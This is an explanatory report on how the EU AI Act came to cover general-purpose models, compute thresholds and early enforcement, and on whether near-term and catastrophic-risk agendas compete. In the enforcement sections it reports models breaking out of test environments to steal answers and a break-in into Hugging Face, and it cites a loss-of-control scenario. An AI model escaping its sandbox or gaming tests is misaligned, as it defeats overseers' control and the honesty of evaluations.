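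Republican votes will still matter after the Democrats take control of both chambers. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the House that is 290 votes if every member votes, ten times the new caucus's membership at its launch. All the bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

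Some members want a body with more authority than a caucus. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The 1946 committee could hold hearings, demand information and send bills to the House and Senate, and it dominated American nuclear policy for three decades. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, has little faith in Congress to regulate AI. He wrote "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it" in reply to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about AI legislation, and complained that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws meant to regulate them.

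## How the EU AI Act was extended to general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several proposals for regulating frontier models, but the European Union already had rules in force. Those rules are part of the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 to regulate narrow AI such as hiring software and AI in medical devices. The proposal then went to the Council, which represents national governments, and to the elected European Parliament. While they negotiated, general-purpose models became big business, and the legislators added a chapter to cover them.

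### A law built on intended purpose

The proposal's stated aim was largely economic. Its first recital, in the European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), sets out the aim of having one set of rules for the EU market, so that member states do not each restrict AI in their own way, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU already had a method for this with toys, lifts and machinery, in which the law states the essential requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product, files the paperwork and attaches a CE mark, and can then sell it in every member state. National authorities monitor the market and can order a recall.

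The Commission adapted this method by sorting AI systems according to their use. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including safety components of regulated products and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Companies would also have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, but would have no new duties for most other AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this broad approach with the United States, where Congress had passed no law giving anyone general authority over AI.

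The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for a hiring program, because the provider knows what the program is for and can test it on job applications.

Regulating AI by its intended purpose did not work for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could write advertisements, answer questions and summarise CVs, but OpenAI did not sell it for any one of these uses. GPT-3 therefore had no high-risk purpose, and OpenAI would have had almost no duties. A recruitment firm that built a CV-sorting service on GPT-3 would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would have had to describe training data it had never seen and correct biases in a model it could not alter, while OpenAI, which could do both, would have had no obligation to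 help.

The proposal had a different gap for catastrophic risk. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever product it is in. No company would state making pathogens as an intended purpose, so adding more uses to the list would not have closed this gap.

### Adding general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The first change worked against both agendas. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council, proposed text under which a general-purpose system would not automatically fall under the Act. France reversed this in 2022, and EU governments agreed on a common position that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

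The Council's text defined general-purpose AI by its broadly useful functions, such as answering questions, translating and recognising images. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would work out later. But the test was still intended purpose, so a provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. If OpenAI had done this, the recruitment firm would have been breaking the model's terms of use, and OpenAI would again have had few duties.

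Two groups that agreed about little else wanted the Act to go further on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute had been asking since 2021 for the Act to cover these systems. It worried about how they would develop and warned that leaving them out would shift the burden onto the smaller European firms that built on them. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Three weeks later the AI Now Institute, a research organisation co-founded by Kate Crawford, released a policy brief with more than fifty signatories, including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the catastrophic-risk agenda. The brief argued that general-purpose models already caused harm, that some of the harm came from choices about training data that downstream firms could not undo, and that a standard disclaimer should not free developers from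 responsibility.

This was close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021, since both sides wanted the companies that trained the models to have legal duties, but for different reasons. They did not run a joint campaign, so the case does not show that cooperation works. It suggests that legislators can respond when two groups ask for the same thing separately, which takes the groups less effort than forming a coalition. ChatGPT probably influenced the outcome more than either group, because it let every member of Parliament try the technology that the draft had not covered.

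Companies pushed in the other direction. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. That fairly describes the product-safety approach and shows why it suited model developers.

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for providers of all "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The disagreement threatened the whole Act, including its unrelated rules on hiring and policing.

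On 8 December 2023, after about three days of talks, the negotiators agreed on two levels of requirements. Developers of every general-purpose model would have light duties, mainly about documentation and copyright, and only those with the most capable models would have to meet safety requirements. The Future of Life Institute got most of what it had asked for. AI Now's signatories got less, because they had wanted developers to answer for the harms of general-purpose models of every size. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

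### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act regulates general-purpose models according to what they can do rather than their intended purpose. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and could have a large effect on the EU market and spread widely through products built on those models. The relevant harms are to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One of the Act's recitals gives examples from both the catastrophic-risk agenda (weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems of control) and the near-term agenda (discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy).

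All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, give information to the firms that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material. The Act spares many openly released models the first two of these duties unless they carry systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
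- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against theft and attack.

Baum liked general phrases like these because they last, but a company can't tell from them how much evaluation is enough. The legislators asked for a Code of Practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

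The safety chapter tells companies to write down in advance what level of risk they would accept, test for it, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, before release. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it easier to carry out an attack.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
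- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model changes many people's beliefs or behaviour through targeted persuasion or deception.

Three of the four risks are central to the catastrophic-risk agenda, and the fourth, manipulation, belongs to both that agenda and the near-term one. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later moved it out of the compulsory list, over objections from civil-rights groups. Signatories still have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to conclude that there are none.

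A reasonable argument supported the change. Discrimination usually depends on how a bank or employer uses a model, so it is hard to measure in the model alone, and the Act's high-risk rules were supposed to catch it when the model was used. But the change left protection against discrimination dependent on those rules, which had not begun to apply and which the EU would soon postpone.

The code is more exact about incident reporting than most of the American bills. A company has two days to make its first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious breach of its own cybersecurity, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a five-day limit would not have helped with the Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, which Anthropic took about seven months to notice.

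### Counting operations

The Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models carry systemic risk, because officials need a test they can apply before anyone has been hurt. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

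Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and cannot easily disguise it afterwards. It has also tended to rise with ability, since larger models trained on more text usually perform better. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all small companies, because they cannot afford that much computing.

Engineers estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

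operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then works backwards to find how the parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

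Two models that Meta released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of the EU's training-compute threshold. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The larger has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25.

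| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US rules)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier-model law and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act use the same number. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months.

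The formula covers only learning from text, but developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include this computing, along with any used to produce synthetic training data. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations to learn from text and 2 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the EU's threshold, although the formula alone would put it below.

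### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on training compute, which companies usually keep secret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes that the count includes reinforcement learning.

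An American rule that applied only to models above 10^26 would therefore not have covered most of the year's releases from one of the leading companies. It might still have covered Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" allows for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable to be above the threshold. Some bills, including the July FRONTIER Act, also apply to a developer once any of its models crosses the threshold, so a company can be covered even when a particular model is not.

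Better training methods are the main reason the number of operations has become less informative. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a related measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data, and the conditions of the ability tests varied, so small differences mean little. The 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models is harder to attribute to these inconsistencies.

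Nesov's guesses show roughly how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. If training Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods that became available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26. Another threefold gain would cut this to 3.3 × 10^25, well under the American threshold, and two more would cut it to 3.7 × 10^24, under the European threshold as well. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but each reduction would bring in more small developers and more old models that nobody fears.

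Anthropic has asked for one such cut. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is hard to check because the models were OpenAI's, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

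The EU's rule holds up better than a law that relies on compute alone, partly because its threshold is lower and partly because compute is only a first filter. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as test results, the number of users and the kinds of task the model can do. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a model. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model is not especially capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and the Act mentions improvements in algorithms as a reason to do so.

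These powers help only if officials know what a model can do. A developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold, but not if it builds an equally powerful model with less computing. The AI Office would have to identify such a model itself, probably after release. Kaplan's company proposes judging models by their final abilities, their skill at escaping monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. That would address the dangers more directly than counting operations, but it would require many more skilled inspectors.

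### The first months of enforcement

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

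OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before these powers began. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so Benifei's complaint may have been about who heard first.

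The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, and that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission asked about copyright at the same time, and Euractiv describes an avalanche of such requests. One small office was thus using the same power for musicians and publishers as for people worried about loss of control. This saves money, but copyright and safety compete for the same staff.

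On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took a tougher tone, telling AI companies to "get their house in order" and saying that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). These product-safety powers suit a model that customers use over the internet, because the company can switch it off in the EU at once. They would do little about a model that somebody had already downloaded or stolen, or one that had never been on the market.

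Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, considers the Act perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The summer's incidents are a difficult test of that view. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

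The lawyers who responded argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, and they have a strong textual case. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory. A laboratory test does not meet that definition just because the model breaks out of it to steal the answers.

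The Commission can reply that once a model is on the market, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers its whole life, which the Commission's guidelines say begins at the start of the main training run. A company that sells a model can therefore be held responsible for how it tested the model before release as well as how it tests it now. This argument may be enough for incidents involving models that companies sell, but it is much weaker for the OpenAI prototype that was never meant for release. As of early December the dispute was unresolved, and the courts may eventually have to decide it.

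The weakness comes from the Act's origin in product law. A toy cannot hurt a child before it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for the rules to start when the toy goes on sale. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the legislators replaced intended purpose with capability, but they kept the principle that regulation begins when a product goes on the market. By contrast, the SAFE AI Act draft in Congress, which had the advantage of being written after the incidents, covers internal use from the start.

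The EU is building the expertise that Baum hoped regulation would create. The panel of independent scientists first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate general-purpose models from outside. Much of this capacity is new. The staff who wrote the rules for hiring software and medical devices were not already equipped to test whether a model can escape.

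### Postponing the high-risk rules

The Commission originally designed the whole Act around the rules for high-risk uses, but those rules will now apply last. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The AI part postponed the duties for systems on the list of sensitive uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

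Industry had asked for a delay, and there were also practical reasons for one. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was expected. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission who their single point of contact would be.

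The Omnibus also added a near-term measure, a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of people without their consent. Support for a ban had grown after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. The ban also covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and it applies from 2 December 2026.

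| Part of the Act | Agenda it mainly serves | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, including social scoring | Near-term | February 2025 |
| Documents and copyright, all general-purpose models | Near-term, with some use to both | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Safety duties for models with systemic risk | Catastrophic-risk | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Labels on chatbots and AI-made media | Near-term | August 2026, with some marking duties delayed to December 2026 |
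| Ban on nudification apps | Near-term | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Near-term | December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Near-term | August 2028, originally August 2027 |

Supporters of catastrophic-risk policy gained time by adding safety duties to a bill already under negotiation. The Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission had proposed a separate law on the day ChatGPT appeared, and it had moved at the same speed, it would have entered into force in about March 2026. With the same waiting periods, the Commission could not have fined a model developer until March 2028, about 19 months later than under the Act. A separate law might also not have passed at all.

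It is less clear that the near-term side lost by it. The argument over general-purpose models put the deal at risk in 2023, but the deal survived. The amount of preparation the high-risk rules require is a simpler explanation for their delay than competition between the agendas. They need technical standards for dozens of uses and working authorities in 27 countries, while the safety duties fall on a handful of companies, under one regulator and one code. The nudification ban also serves the near-term agenda, and it took effect about four months after the Omnibus became law because a ban on one kind of product needs much less preparation.

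Still, the people the 2021 proposal was meant to protect are waiting for its protections. Someone whom a biased program turns down for a job in 2026 can use data protection and discrimination law, but not the AI Act's rules on data, records and human oversight. Some systems will remain outside the rules even after December 2027, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers change the design significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets companies sell more systems that can qualify for this exemption.

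## Whether each agenda draws effort from the other, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 the EU could fine a developer for failing to assess whether people might lose control of its models, but the AI Act's duties for hiring software were still a year away. Critics of the catastrophic-risk agenda had feared something like this in 2023, when they revived Kate Crawford's 2016 argument that worrying about future AI distracts from present harms. Some people who fear a catastrophe complain instead that near-term policy uses up effort and does little to prevent one.

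### The dispute of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, but it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. It asked for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to identify AI-made media.

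The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the letter left out exploited workers, companies taking data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do.

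The two sides disagreed less about policy than their tone suggests. Both wanted watermarks and wanted companies to be held accountable for harm, and both said technology executives should not make these decisions alone. They disagreed about the pause itself and about which dangers deserved the public's attention.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement named no policy and no present harm, so it left the two sides much less to agree on than the previous statement had. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses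 risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the machines*, objected that the editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong. This is fair, because needless worry about extinction wastes some time, while neglecting a real danger could be fatal. But it shows only that the distraction might be worthwhile, not that it isn't happening.

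The critics claimed that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, diverts money, takes up legislators' time, and benefits AI companies. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

### Public concern

Only the claim about the public has been tested by experiment. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

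Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they occurred.

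If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who read about existential threats should rate immediate risks lower. The table shows how their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
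| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

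Six of the seven differences run against the distraction argument. The exception, the second study's result for impact, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it, and the third study's figures imply a true difference between about −0.2 and +0.4 points out of ten, so a large fall is unlikely. However, the third study wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one. The article's title is therefore slightly too strong, and its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is more accurate.

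The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but participants still rated immediate risks as more likely.

Some people on the catastrophic-risk side have treated these experiments as settling the question. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Reading five headlines in an experiment is different from following months of news coverage. More importantly, the experiments provide no evidence about funding or legislatures, because a person can rate every risk highly, while a foundation that spends more of its budget on one risk has less for the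 others.

Extinction warnings may have too little effect on the public to displace other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and are bad at imagining exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Most of the team work in advocacy or communications, so they have a professional interest in messaging, but their result fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected.

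### Money

The two agendas are more likely to compete for money, since a donor can spend a dollar only once. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. The paper complains that "outsized resources" go to effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Its main example is the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research.

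That large sum might never have gone to bias audits. Open Philanthropy grew out of the effective altruism movement, and without AI safety its donors might have spent more on pandemics or malaria. The claim would be better supported if the usual funders of near-term work had cut their grants after the warnings of spring 2023.

The Ford Foundation, one of the largest of these funders, did the opposite. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual rate from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, though they gave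 no timetable.

These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower shift. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, and they might have given even more if nobody had been warning about extinction. The warnings may instead have helped by making donors think about AI at all. Diversion seems more likely in government research budgets than in private ones, because officials often pay for both kinds of work from the same fund. Loi and colleagues mention the UK's Alignment Project, which, with help from several governments, pays for research on controlling advanced AI, but they do not identify any near-term programme that lost money to it.

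### Legislative time

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts both money and legislators' attention. Some legislators agreed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in 2024 a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.

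President Biden's executive order, signed at the end of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the largest training runs, and Buolamwini praised how much it covered. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained ​that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

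In Congress, too, most of the time spent on AI still went to present concerns. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he helped run the Senate's AI forums. The catastrophic-risk movement therefore had access to an important office. But the forums and the roadmap that followed mostly covered subjects other than catastrophic risk, so this access does not seem to have pushed those subjects aside.

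The clearest loss for the near-term side was in the EU's Code of Practice, whose drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every company must assess. Like the British summit, the code had a short list of priorities, so adding one subject could mean dropping another. An executive order can cover both, but time for votes in the House of Representatives is also limited. If House leaders use that time in 2027 for bills on frontier models while bills on privacy or children's safety wait, there will be much better evidence for the distraction argument than there was in 2023.

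### Who benefits from talk of AGI

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told a reporter that the pause letter promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that the foundation of Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was a major donor to the institute.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute developed the point into a broader critique of talk about AGI. Companies tell investors that AGI is close to raise money for computing. Governments then hesitate to regulate and try to help their own companies win a race. Warnings of extinction can have the same effect, because they also portray AI as immensely powerful and make keeping it from China seem urgent. The debate narrows to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. Nurses who know how AI would affect a hospital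 ward, or parents who object to face recognition in classrooms, have less say than technologists.

Later events have undermined part of this critique. AI Now cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it described existing models as shallow. Researchers have since turned out to be too pessimistic about progress, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were not shallow. OpenAI's models are powerful, even though OpenAI may profit from saying so. The point about expertise holds up better, since a nurse's knowledge of the ward is useful however soon AGI arrives.

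Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because worrying costs it nothing now. If AI remains controllable, the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This describes the 2023 statement well, since an executive could sign it without accepting any rule, but it doesn't fit the EU's fines or the American bills that would let an official halt a model. An executive's support for a specific and expensive rule is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a warning.

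AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and objects mainly to treating AGI as the only thing that matters. Loi and colleagues think the two sides cannot have a genuine dialogue while longtermists reason by expected value, because the number of future lives will outweigh any violation of rights today. They also object that the probability of extinction is a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by repeated trials.

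Concern about catastrophe does not depend on counting future people. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The objection to made-up probabilities is a good one, but even someone who rejects expected-value reasoning altogether may want a law requiring a company to prove that it can shut down its models. The two sides could support such a law for different reasons, which is called an incompletely theorized agreement.

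### The complaint from the catastrophic-risk side

The reverse objection also starts from scarcity. Few people work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and if AGI is only a few years away, they don't have a year to spend on a law that won't help. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a way to identify such laws in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The method requires anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and to ask at each step what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

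One of the group's examples is liability. In the story, set in 2027, an American company, OpenBrain, is using a system named Agent-4 to do its research fifty times faster. OpenBrain doesn't know whether it can trust Agent-4, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. A law that makes developers pay for harm might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

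Retraining programmes do no better. They helped in the past because workers displaced by a machine could move to jobs that machines could not do. AGI could do many of those jobs, and might soon learn to build robots for the rest.

The AI Futures Project does not discuss bias or privacy laws, but most of them would help even less than liability in its scenario. OpenBrain's managers could pass every audit of hiring software and check the age of every customer, and they would still have to decide what to do about Agent-4. If this is roughly how a catastrophe would happen, a catastrophic-risk group that campaigns for such laws is taking time away from its own problem.

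Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the same group, describes what might be worth the effort instead. Marsh thinks that many proposals look good until someone traces their effects, and is fully comfortable with only a few. The post recommends two:

- Congress should create a small joint committee on AGI for about two years, with its own staff and the power to subpoena the heads of AI companies.
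- The government should keep a register of advanced AI chips, and prepare equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

The chip measures are meant to let the United States and China check each other's compliance if they agree to slow down. Marsh thinks such an agreement would be much safer than a race. Neither recommendation extends an instrument made for present harms. Marsh considered using the existing congressional committees on technology, but found them too large and too busy.

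This reasoning depends heavily on which scenario is chosen. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its liability example fails if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because courts would still exist to enforce the law. It also warns that people who write a detailed scenario tend to become too confident in it. The Hugging Face break-in resembled neither a takeover nor ordinary crime, and a liability law could have given the developer a reason to take more care. Someone who tested policies only against a race to superintelligence would have rejected such a law.

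The method also works poorly for policies whose main effect is to make another policy possible. The EU's original rules for hiring software would have looked irrelevant in a scenario about Agent-4, but the bill containing them gave legislators a place to add the duties on general-purpose models.

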